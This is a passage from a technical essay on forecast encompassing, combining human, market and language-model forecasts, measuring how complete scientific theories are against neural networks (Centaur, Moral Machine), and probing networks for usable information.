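Regressing A's errors on B's forecast has a related problem, because if A exaggerates, any forecast based on the same information can predict its errors. Clements and Harvey's formulas imply that all three versions lead to the same conclusion about whether B gets any weight if A's forecasts need no rescaling. Otherwise, the restricted versions can wrongly indicate that A doesn't encompass B.

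Their simulations also favour free weights when statistical models produced the forecasts. In runs with twice as many forecasts as observations for fitting the models, a test that should raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time raised one about 14 percent of the time when the weights had to sum to one, and 8 to 10 percent of the time when A's weight was fixed at 1. Errors in fitting the models had little effect on the test with free weights, which was also generally better at detecting information that was there.

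### How the test misleads

Using free weights doesn't fix a test with too few cases. Suppose the rooms explain much less of the price, so that *S2* has a variance of 0.01. B's correct weight is still 1, but with 100 houses its standard error is also about 1. It would take about 400 houses for the weight to be two standard errors above zero. A researcher with 100 would probably report that A encompasses B, even though the sample was too small to show otherwise.

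Nested models cause a more technical problem. Suppose one formula predicts the price from floor area, and a larger one uses both floor area and the number of windows. If windows don't affect price, then with enough data their coefficient in the larger formula will be close to zero, and the two formulas will make nearly the same forecasts. The usual test divides an average by an estimate of its sampling error. Here both shrink towards zero, so the standard thresholds for significance don't apply.

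Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, explains that earlier remedies need special thresholds, which researchers often have to find by simulation. His own remedy computes one of the two averages in the test by splitting the cases into two unequal groups, averaging each group, and giving the two group averages equal weight. This keeps the sampling error from vanishing, so the ordinary thresholds apply again.

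Even a regression with free weights can mislead if simple rescaling can't correct A's miscalibration. If A reports the cube of *S1*, anyone can recover *S1* from her report. But a linear regression can't undo the cube, so it gives weight to another agent who reports *S1* itself and knows nothing more. One remedy is to fit a curve from A's forecasts to the outcomes on separate data, then test whether B adds information to the corrected forecast.

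Researchers can also miss information by ruling out negative weights, as Clements and Harvey say these tests typically do. Suppose *Y* and the noise *N* are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Forecaster A observes *Y* + *N*, and forecaster B observes *Y* + 2*N*. A's best forecast is half of what she observes, with a mean squared error of 0.5, and B's is a fifth of what he observes, with a mean squared error of 0.8. Yet four times A's forecast minus five times B's is exactly *Y*, because B's observation contains more of the same noise and subtracting his forecast can remove it from A's. A test that doesn't allow negative weights would give B's forecast a weight of zero and miss this information.

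An average over questions can also hide information. B's disagreements with A might point towards the truth on half of the questions and away from it by the same amount on the other half. A single weight for the whole set would then be zero, although separate weights would help on both halves. Tiwari and colleagues derive the gain from fitting separate weights, which was small in their data.

### Information that neither forecast shows

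A weighted sum can't use information that depends on how the two forecasts fit together. DeGroot's two experts, whose forecasts agree exactly when it rains, show part of the problem. Each expert alone has a Brier score of 0.1875, and the best weighted sum, with a constant, lowers this only to 0.141. The regression correctly detects that each expert adds information, but misses most of what they know together.

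Combining the forecasts can miss all the information that the second predictor adds. For example, toss two fair coins and record each as 0 or 1. Let *Y* be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the two results differ and 0 if they match. A sees one coin and B sees the other. Whatever A's coin shows, *Y* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so A always forecasts one half, and so does B. Each forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, and no combination of them can do better. But the states of A and B together determine *Y*, because each state includes the result of one coin.

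In this example, A encompasses B but doesn't contain B's predictive information. The chance that *Y* is 1 is one half given A's state alone, but 0 or 1 given both states. A more flexible regression on the forecasts wouldn't reveal this information, because both forecasts are constant. Asking each agent to predict the other's forecast recovered the shared signal in an earlier example, but here each agent would just answer "one half".

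To find the information, a researcher would need the coins themselves and would have to include their product in the regression. A weighted sum of the two coins would fail because neither coin alone is correlated with *Y*. So a zero weight on B's forecast is weak evidence that B's state adds nothing, especially if the outcome might depend on combinations of facts that the two predictors hold separately.

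### Doctors and algorithms

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tested whether emergency doctors know something that a standard risk score leaves out. The study covered 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals. The risk score, Glasgow-Blatchford, rates such patients on nine characteristics, including blood pressure and pulse. The study treated each decision to admit a patient as a forecast of a bad outcome, defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or discharge followed by readmission within 30 days.

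The score looks at least as good as the doctors on accuracy alone. The doctors admitted 86 percent of patients, caught 99 percent of the bad outcomes, and were right 55 percent of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 caught 98 percent and was right 60 percent of the time. A threshold of 7 raised accuracy to 79 percent but caught only 73 percent of the bad outcomes.

Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics and, instead of running a regression, swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors know nothing beyond those characteristics, swapping should remove mistakes about as often as it adds them. A swap changes the number of mistakes only if the doctors admitted one of the two patients and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Among 1,000 identical pairs, 42 swaps would have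 added mistakes and 2 would have removed them. A result like that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

This is stronger than showing that the doctors' decisions improve on the score. The pairs match on the score's inputs, so the result applies to any algorithm that uses only those nine characteristics, however it weights or combines them. Doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, for example, which the score omits.

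The test doesn't measure how useful the extra knowledge is, and only 44 of the 1,000 pairs provided any evidence on the question. Alur and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't account for forecasts that change the outcome. That could matter in a hospital, where admission affects a patient's treatment. Specialists, rather than the emergency doctors, usually decided on the urgent procedures, which lessens this concern.

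The emergency doctors could talk to their patients, but experts may also add information when they see only what the algorithm sees. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), three radiologists and eight algorithms looked for a collapsed lung in the same 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. All eight algorithms labelled 148 of the patients (29.6 percent) as having the condition, so their labels couldn't separate the sick from the healthy within this group. One radiologist cleared 42.9 percent of the healthy patients in this group while identifying 84 percent of the sick ones.

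The algorithms had the same images as the radiologists, so the information was available to them, but their labels didn't reflect it. The algorithms might still have held some of it internally, because a yes-or-no label discards any finer score behind it. The radiologists' advantage may also be slightly overstated, because the correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, and agreeing with them may partly reflect shared habits of reading X-rays.

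In the same paper, people judged from photographs whether a group had escaped from a puzzle room. A model that used 33 features of the photographs was right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the best group of people. Among photographs to which the model gave similar probabilities, people's guesses still helped predict which groups had escaped. People saw the whole photograph, so they could use details that the 33 features left out.

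### Language models and prediction markets

Prediction markets are a hard test for AI forecasters because many traders have already put their information into the price. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70 percent.

The AIA Forecaster is a system of language-model agents that search the news and reconcile their forecasts. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compared it with market prices on 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology. The market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.111 against the system's 0.126. They then fitted a weighted average of the two, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The system got a weight of 0.33, with a 95 percent interval from 0.12 to 0.47. On questions left out of the fitting, the average scored 0.106, so adding the weaker forecaster lowered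 the market's Brier score by about 4 percent. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each at five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 separate events would.

On 76 other market questions, the system did better than the market, scoring 0.075 against 0.097. The market got a weight of 0.14, and the average scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. The paper concludes that the market added nothing, but the interval for the market's weight runs from 0 to 0.58, which is too wide to exclude a substantial contribution.

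Fair and Shiller's rule about future information is especially hard to enforce for a system that searches the web. In a test, a system asked to forecast a share price as of July could find an article that was updated in December and gives the answer. Alur, Stadie and colleagues estimate that about 1.65 percent of search results leaked later information in some form. When they dropped every result their automatic checker flagged, the system's Brier score on another set of questions rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

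Tiwari and colleagues found a benefit despite a larger gap in accuracy. They took 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and asked four open-weight language models to forecast the same questions without search. The best model's loss was 24.94 percent higher than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones still gave a loss 3.35 percent lower than that of the existing forecasts alone, with an interval from 1.80 to 4.90 percent. They recalibrated the existing forecasts before making this comparison, so the improvement doesn't include gains from correcting a simple exaggeration in those forecasts.

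The models contributed less where more people had traded or forecast. This is consistent with a larger crowd leaving less for a model to add, though Tiwari and colleagues point out that participation doesn't measure accuracy directly. Giving the models the existing forecast first roughly halved what they added, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 in Brier score. To test whether B has information of its own, it is therefore better to get B's forecast before giving it A's. Giving B the market price may still help when the aim is only a better final forecast. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports a gain from mixing market prices with the forecasts of language models that had been given those prices.

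Other recent results are negative. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average forecast of four language models had a Brier score of 0.219 just before the questions closed, compared with 0.176 for the market. An equal blend scored 0.189, and a blend with 20 percent weight on the models scored 0.179. No positive weight on the models would have beaten the market on these questions. The Brier score of a blend is a quadratic function of the weight, so the scores at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 determine the curve. It predicts the reported 0.179 at a weight of 0.2, and its lowest point is at a weight of about −0.13.

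*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) also found no gain, in a tournament where people and language models forecast the success of new ventures. Combining the best human evaluator with the best model did no better than the model alone, and no other human–model pair showed a benefit. The people and models made their judgments separately, so the result doesn't show what they could have done working together.

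*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that studies typically don't find that people and AI systems decide better together than the better of the two does alone. This is compatible with the hospital result, because *Auditing for Human Expertise* presents its test as a check on a necessary condition for such gains. A doctor may know about the blood thinners and still be unable to tell when that should overrule the score.

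## Comparing a neural network with a scientific theory it outpredicts

When a neural network predicts new cases better than a scientific theory that uses the same input, the data must contain some regularity that the theory misses.

As with the two agents in the house example, outpredicting a theory doesn't show that a network contains what the theory got right. Even if the theory's forecasts add nothing to the network's, the network may predict in a different way. For example, a network can forecast a planet's position without representing the force that moves it. But researchers can use the network to find out how much the theory misses, and in which cases.

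### How much the theory misses

To separate what a theory misses from noise that nobody could predict, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare the theory with both a naive baseline and the best achievable predictor:

completeness = (naive loss − theory's loss) / (naive loss − lowest achievable loss)

A theory that predicts no better than the baseline is 0 percent complete, and one that predicts as well as the input allows is 100 percent complete.

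Their first example uses data from 179 students. For each of 50 lotteries, the students named the smallest sure payment they would prefer to the lottery. Each lottery had two possible payouts. The baseline predicts that people will name the lottery's average payout. Cumulative prospect theory, an influential account of how people treat risk, replaces each probability with a decision weight. With the values that Fudenberg and colleagues fitted, a 5 percent chance counts as about 10 percent and a 90 percent chance as about 61 percent.

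A lookup table with one row per lottery, containing the lottery's average price in the training data, provided an estimate of the lowest achievable loss. With enough prices per lottery, no predictor that uses only the amounts and the probability can do better.

| Predictor | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout (baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
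| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory lowers the error by 103.81 − 67.38 = 36.43, which is about 95% of the largest possible reduction, 103.81 − 65.58 = 38.23.

The lookup table predicts better than prospect theory without using any of the theory's variables. It consists of 50 averages, one for each lottery. Anyone could compute a decision weight from a lottery's description, but the table doesn't. It also couldn't make a prediction for a 51st lottery, as prospect theory can.

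The high score also means that a network could beat prospect theory by a wide margin on these lotteries only if it had some other input, such as the same person's answers to other lotteries.

A theory's completeness also depends on the cases it is tested on. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested a theory that people playing unfamiliar three-action games differ in how many steps they think ahead. The theory mispredicted 49 percent of choices in one set of games and 44 percent in another, but it was about equally complete on both, at 68 and 67 percent. In a third set, where one action was much better than the rest against a random opponent, it mispredicted 28 percent and was 97 percent complete. On the third task, predicting the sequences people write when they try to imitate coin tosses, the best theory was only 24 percent complete.

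A lookup table needs many answers for each input. When inputs rarely repeat, researchers often use the loss of a flexible machine-learning algorithm instead. If that loss is higher than the best achievable, the theory will look more complete than it is. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several such comparisons found economic models nearly complete, while others found them much less accurate than the algorithms. It adds that, with more data, the algorithms might still outpredict the models that seemed nearly complete.

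A theory can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, and Fudenberg and colleagues couldn't rule this out for prospect theory. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports a second measure, restrictiveness, alongside completeness. According to *Theory as data compression* (2026), researchers draw synthetic data sets from a range of eligible patterns and measure how closely the theory can fit them. A theory that fits nearly all of them would have looked nearly complete however people had behaved.

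### Amending the theory where the network disagrees

Completeness gives the size of the gap but not its cause. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose a way to find the cause:

1. Fit a network to a large data set.
2. Fit a simple, readable theory to the same data.
3. Find the cases where their predictions differ most.
4. Work out what those cases have in common and add it to the theory.
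5. Refit the theory and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.

It might seem simpler to compare the theory with the data directly. But in a large data set, the biggest mismatches are often noise. Let *f*(*x*) be people's true tendency in case *x*, *g*(*x*) the theory's prediction, and *y* the observed response, which has noise of variance σ². Then

average of (*y* − *g*(*x*))² = average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² + σ²

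The method replaces *y* with the network's prediction. The network makes errors, but they shrink as the data set grows. Once they are small enough compared with the noise, the theory's disagreements with the network are a better guide to its real mistakes than its disagreements with *y*. Nobody can observe *f*, so Agrawal and colleagues treated the network as good enough once it outpredicted the theory. This condition is looser, because a network can outpredict a poor theory while its own errors are still larger than the noise.

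They applied the method to about 15 million choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks whom a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. Each choice was between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory gave each type of character a value and added up the values in each group. It subtracted a penalty if saving that group required the car to swerve, and another if the group was crossing illegally. The theory had 22 parameters and the network more than 3,000. The theory predicted better on small samples, but on the largest ones the network was right 76.8 percent of the time and the theory 75.6 percent.

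The largest mismatch between the theory and the data came from a dilemma with four people on one side and a dog and three cats on the other. In the data, 99.4 percent of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The theory predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent. In 44 similar dilemmas, the share ranged from 11.3 to 25.5 percent, so Agrawal and colleagues dismissed the outlier as noise. With 649 participants, chance alone is an unlikely cause, and a fault in the data seems more plausible. Either way, changing the theory to fit this dilemma would have made the theory worse.

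The theory's largest disagreements with the network revealed a mistake in the theory. In these dilemmas, a person crossed illegally in front of the car and an animal crossed legally in the other lane. Most participants swerved to save the person. The theory often predicted the opposite, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours people over animals whatever the lane or the signal. They then added other contrasts, such as young against old, and later combinations of them. After four rounds, the theory, too, was right 76.8 percent of the time.

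We can express this as completeness, the share of a benchmark's improvement over guessing that the theory achieves. A lookup table reached 80.4 percent accuracy, although Agrawal and colleagues inflated that figure by scoring the table on the same answers they used to build it. Against the table, four rounds of amendment raised the theory from 84 to 88 percent complete. Against the network, the theory was 96 percent complete before any amendment, so the choice of benchmark matters more here than all four rounds.

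They also tested whether the network already had the information in the new rules. When they gave it the first six contrasts as extra inputs, it improved on small data sets but barely changed on large ones. This suggests that with enough data, the network had already learned the predictive information in the contrasts from the lists of characters. It is not evidence that any part of the network represents "people against animals" as the theory does.

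The amended theory made new mistakes, some of which led to new hypotheses. For example, the rule favouring people over animals failed when the people were criminals. In a new experiment with a preregistered analysis, participants choosing between a dog and a human saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other people, and the difference was significant in all 18 comparisons. A second experiment tested whether people excuse children for crossing illegally when no adult is with them, and 10 of its 12 predictions held. A third tested how people treat pedestrians when there is no crossing signal, and all eight predictions held. These results are better evidence for the new rules than the 1.2-point gain in accuracy, which other rules might also have produced.

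The researchers, rather than the network, named the rules. Agrawal and colleagues defend this step because a network can also pick up spurious patterns, as when models trained on medical images used features specific to one hospital. But another team could have grouped the same disagreements differently and ended up with a different, equally accurate theory.

### Centaur

Scientific regret minimization normally requires enough data from one experiment to train a network. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single model on text transcriptions of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They adapted the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices and called the result Centaur. They left Llama's own parameters fixed and added 0.15 percent as many new ones.

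Centaur was tested first on participants and then on experiments that were not in its training data. The table gives the average log loss, using natural logarithms.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
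| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for a loss of 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had a specialised model.

The comparison favours Centaur in two ways. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could read a participant's earlier choices and adapt to their habits. On the task with a third option, the specialised model used parameters from a two-option task. Its loss of 0.98 is close to the 1.10 that random guessing among three options would score, so much of the gap between the two models reflects how poorly those parameters transferred.

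Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to amend a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula. On the Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit that also penalizes extra parameters, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

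Binz and colleagues then examined choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In each, a person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. So they replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, which allows one reliable expert to outweigh a majority. The new formula scored 71.7.

A short formula and a network with 70 billion parameters therefore fit these choices about equally well. Binz and colleagues took the formula's variables from DeepSeek-R1's explanation and their own reading of the hard cases. They did not need to examine Centaur's internal representations, and they leave that to future work. They also scored the amended formula on the same data they had used to amend it, so a new experiment like those in the moral study would be a fairer test.

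### Predicting choices without the task

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices. If people in a two-option task repeat their last choice 80 percent of the time, a predictor that uses only this fact has a log loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing, without any information about the options. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur beat specialised models even when they gave it no psychological task, and that it underperformed on other tasks when they removed the choice history.

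Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a harsher version of this test on the four tasks where Centaur did best. They altered the text in three ways:

- **No instructions:** they removed the instructions and kept the record of what happened on each trial.
- **Choices only:** they removed everything except the sequence of choices.
- **Misleading instructions:** they replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J.

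Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with misleading ones. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The choices-only test is the most informative of the three, because in the other two Centaur could have inferred the task from the record of points won and lost. The misleading-instruction test is also hard to interpret because the recorded choices came from people who had read the original instructions and did not always press J. A good predictor of the next choice should therefore give more weight to the record than to the instruction to always press J. By ignoring that instruction, Centaur doesn't behave like a participant who has just received it, but it may still have understood it.

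Liu and Ding also found that Centaur predicted best on all four tasks when given the original text, so it did use information about the task. Binz and colleagues' simulations also support this. They had Centaur perform some tasks from start to finish, feeding back its own choices so that it had no human history to copy. On a task that involves exploring two options, it earned an average reward of 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored about as much as they did. Repeating the last choice couldn't produce that result on its own.

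The evidence suggests that Centaur uses both the task and the sequence of choices. Some of its lead may therefore come from habits that the specialised theories were not designed to describe. Adding a term for repeated choices to each theory and rerunning the comparison could test this.

Other critics tested whether Centaur shares human limits. Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it recalls more digits than people can and responds at superhuman speed. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helps predict how long people take to make it, but this can be true even if Centaur produces implausible times when asked to respond itself. If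 a memory limit doesn't affect people's choices in an experiment, a model without that limit can predict those choices perfectly.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even a model that passed such tests might teach psychologists nothing about why people behave as they do. Musslick (2025) distinguishes explaining behaviour from simulating it. A simulator of human participants need not share their mechanisms, just as AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins without modelling how they fold. But it must reproduce known experimental effects and generalize to new experiments, and Musslick judges that Centaur doesn't yet do this reliably enough.

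Binz and colleagues describe a model that predicts behaviour as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition, and say that the next step is to translate Centaur into such a theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reads them as making the stronger claim that Centaur is itself a candidate for that theory, and that its match to human behaviour is a sign of shared mechanisms.

### Predicting brain activity

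Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's activations predict brain activity. In tests like this, researchers scan people's brains during a task and run the network on the same task. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the activity of a brain region from the activations of one layer. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on scans they didn't use to fit the regression.

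In the first test, 94 people made 300 choices each in a scanner. Centaur's activations predicted their brain activity better than Llama's did, although neither model had been trained on brain data. In a second test, five people read 1,000 sentences. Centaur's average gain in correlation over Llama was only 0.007, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0002 to 0.013, and the gain wasn't significant in any single layer.

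A high score shows that some weighted sum of the network's activations tracks the region's activity. Networks with different internals can get the same score because the regression is free to choose the weights. Let *h* be the activations of one network's layer, and suppose that another network's layer holds *Mh*, where *M* is an invertible matrix that mixes them. Any prediction *w* · *h* from the first layer can also be written as a weighted sum of the second layer's activations, with weights *wM*⁻¹. Ordinary regression therefore gives both layers the same score, even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. (Binz and colleagues used a regression that penalizes large weights, which can separate the scores somewhat.)

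Two networks can also get similar scores because the features they track tend to occur together. Suppose a brain region responds to the shapes of objects, and a network that tracks shape predicts the region's activity with a correlation of 0.7. Another network tracks only texture, which has a correlation of 0.9 with shape in the test pictures. If texture is related to the region's activity only through shape, the second network scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. To separate the two networks clearly, researchers would need pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

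The method also favours large networks over small theories. When Binz and colleagues used the variables of a conventional cognitive model instead of Centaur's activations, the score dropped substantially. They attribute Centaur's advantage to how much its representations can express. A cognitive model might describe exactly how people choose and still score badly, because a scan also picks up activity related to seeing the screen and pressing a button.

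*Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, describes an experiment by Sexton and Love that went beyond regression. They translated recorded brain activity into a network's activations and checked how well the network then categorized objects. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a late layer. This counts against the claim that successive layers of the network correspond to successive areas of the visual system, no matter how well each layer predicts brain activity.

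### Whether a model that predicts also explains

Researchers who think such networks explain vision don't claim that they match the brain in every detail, such as having as many units in a layer as there are neurons in the corresponding area. Colaço and colleagues cite Cao and Yamins, who propose that the network's operations are equivalent to activities in the visual system at a more abstract level. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology that researchers can extend and use to study both the broad structure of cognition and individual phenomena.

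Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, dispute that networks are even a highly promising model, partly because networks rely too much on texture to classify objects. In their response to commentators, they report wide agreement that psychological research should play a central role in building better models. The remaining dispute is partly about whether a failure like the texture bias is a fault to fix in the next network or a sign that the whole approach is wrong.

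*Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) argues that models of the brain give scientists less understanding as they predict better. For nearly three decades, researchers decoded movements from the brain using the simple rule that each neuron fires most for movement in one direction and less as the movement turns away from it. Researchers now think the rule's assumptions are false, but a scientist can tell roughly what it will predict without running it. Newer decoders are more accurate but harder to follow. The moral-dilemma theory and the product-choice formula are partial exceptions to this trade-off, because both came to fit about as well as a network and remained readable.

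For van Deemter (2023), in *Dimensions of Explanatory Value in NLP Models*, predictive performance is only one part of a model's explanatory value. Let *M* be the claim that a model is correct, *D* the test data and *X* everything else we know. By Bayes' theorem,

P(*M* | *D*, *X*) ∝ P(*D* | *M*, *X*) × P(*M* | *X*)

The first factor on the right measures how well the model predicts the data, and the second how plausible it was beforehand. If *M* is the claim that people choose the way Centaur does, Centaur's good predictions raise the first factor, but its mismatch with what psychologists know about human memory lowers the second. If the aim is only to forecast choices, van Deemter would consider this mismatch irrelevant.

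Colaço and colleagues similarly advise researchers to say which features of a model they attribute to the brain, since an objection to the model matters only if it concerns one of those features. According to the amended moral theory, people follow a specific rule that favours humans over animals but protects criminals less, and an experiment could test whether they do. Centaur's low loss doesn't identify any feature that the network shares with people, so researchers have to propose one before they can test it.

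## Checking that information in a network is accessible and used

Researchers can look for a theory's variables in a network's activations. Suppose theory B forecasts house prices from the number of bedrooms in a written description, and network A makes better forecasts from the same description. Researchers could check whether A's activations contain the number of bedrooms. If A is a modern language model, its activations almost certainly do, regardless of how well A predicts prices.

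### Why presence is too weak a claim

Write *X* for a network's input, *R* for a representation that the network computes from it, and *T* for the quantity of interest. The mutual information between *T* and *R* is

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

As before, H(*T* | *R*) is the lowest average log loss of any forecast based on *R*, and H(*T*) is the lowest without *R*. The data-processing inequality is the rule that

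I(*T*; *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *X*)

Seeing a network's representation of an input can't improve on the best forecast someone could already make from the input and the network, because she could compute the representation herself. This remains true after training, because what the network learned is in its weights, which are the same for every input.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this inequality to challenge a popular line of research that looked for grammar inside BERT, an early language model. BERT computes its layers from the sentence, so the layers can't hold more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. They argued that the layers don't hold less either. There are infinitely many possible activations for every possible sentence, so two sentences should almost never produce exactly the same activations.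 If they never do, one can in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the layers must hold as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. By this measure, researchers don't need to search BERT's layers to find out how much grammatical information they hold.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences get different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved this for decoder-only transformers, which include most current language models. If the weights start at random and training proceeds in the usual way, the probability that two given different prompts produce the same activations at the last token is zero. Rounding the weights heavily could break this guarantee, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no such pair in billions of comparisons across six models. They also recovered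 exact prompts from activations by trying possible tokens one position at a time until the activations matched. Their method needs the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last position alone to future work.

For these models, full containment is nearly useless as a test. Someone with A's state could recover the text and use it to compute the state of any model B that takes the same text as input, so A fully contains B. The theorem also covers the random weights a model has before training, so even an untrained transformer that forecasts no better than chance contains the state of every theory whose state is computed from the same text.

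### Information that a given reader can use

Intercepted messages in cipher carry a lot of mutual information about an enemy's plans, but they are no help to someone who can't decrypt them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on who is reading. Let *V* be a class of readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader *f* in the class looks at *x* and gives a probability *f*[*x*](*y*) to each possible value *y*. The lowest average log loss within the class is

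H*ᵥ*(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*)

Write H*ᵥ*(*Y*) for the lowest loss in the class without seeing *X*. The usable information is the improvement:

I*ᵥ*(*X* → *Y*) = H*ᵥ*(*Y*) − H*ᵥ*(*Y* | *X*)

The class must include readers that ignore *x*, so usable information is never negative. If the class contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information.

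The two differ as much as possible when *Y* is the parity of 20 random bits. Parity is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it's even. The bits determine *Y*, so their mutual information with *Y* is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no quantity.

A linear probe multiplies each bit by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. As with the exclusive-or of two coins, no single bit is correlated with the result. So when all the weights are zero, no small change to them lowers the probe's log loss, and because the loss is a convex function of the weights, no large change does either. The best linear probe therefore gives every string a probability of one half and is right 50 percent of the time. A reader that counts the ones and checks whether the count is odd is always right.

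| Reader | Accuracy | Log loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Linear probe on the 20 bits | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Parity calculator on the 20 bits | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linear probe on a layer that stores the parity | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

(Someone could set the weights by hand to guess "even" for up to ten ones and "odd" for more, which is right 59 percent of the time. Training on log loss doesn't lead to those weights.)

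The last row describes a network that computes the parity and stores it in one unit of a later layer. The network creates no information about the parity but makes all of it usable by linear readers, and making information usable is a large part of what a network's layers are for. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such an increase in usable information doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use.

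Whether B adds anything to A also depends on what information a reader can use. Suppose A's state is the 20 bits and B's state is their parity. A contains B's predictive information, since B's state can't improve a forecast that makes full use of A's. But B's state gives a linear reader that already has A's state a full bit of usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure for such cases, which counts what a class of readers can get from one variable beyond what they can get from another.

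### Training a probe

To measure usable information in a network, a researcher chooses a property that she can label, such as whether each word in a sentence is a noun or a verb. She also chooses a class of probes. She runs the network on many sentences without changing its weights, records the activations, and trains a probe from that class to predict the labels from them. She then scores the probe on sentences it hasn't seen.

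A high score may still reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed. In 2019, the best-known test for this came from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always get tag 17 and "run" tag 4, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. No network has any reason to compute them, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. These are their results for part-of-speech tags in one layer of ELMo, another early language model:

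| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predicted the real tags about equally well. But the large nonlinear probe could learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo had already sorted words by part of speech.

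Pimentel and colleagues object that this penalizes probes for memorizing, and that one should use the best available probe to measure how much information is present. They suggest instead comparing the activations with a baseline that is given the word but not the rest of the sentence. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The baseline reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23, so BERT's use of context removed only a further 0.16 bits.

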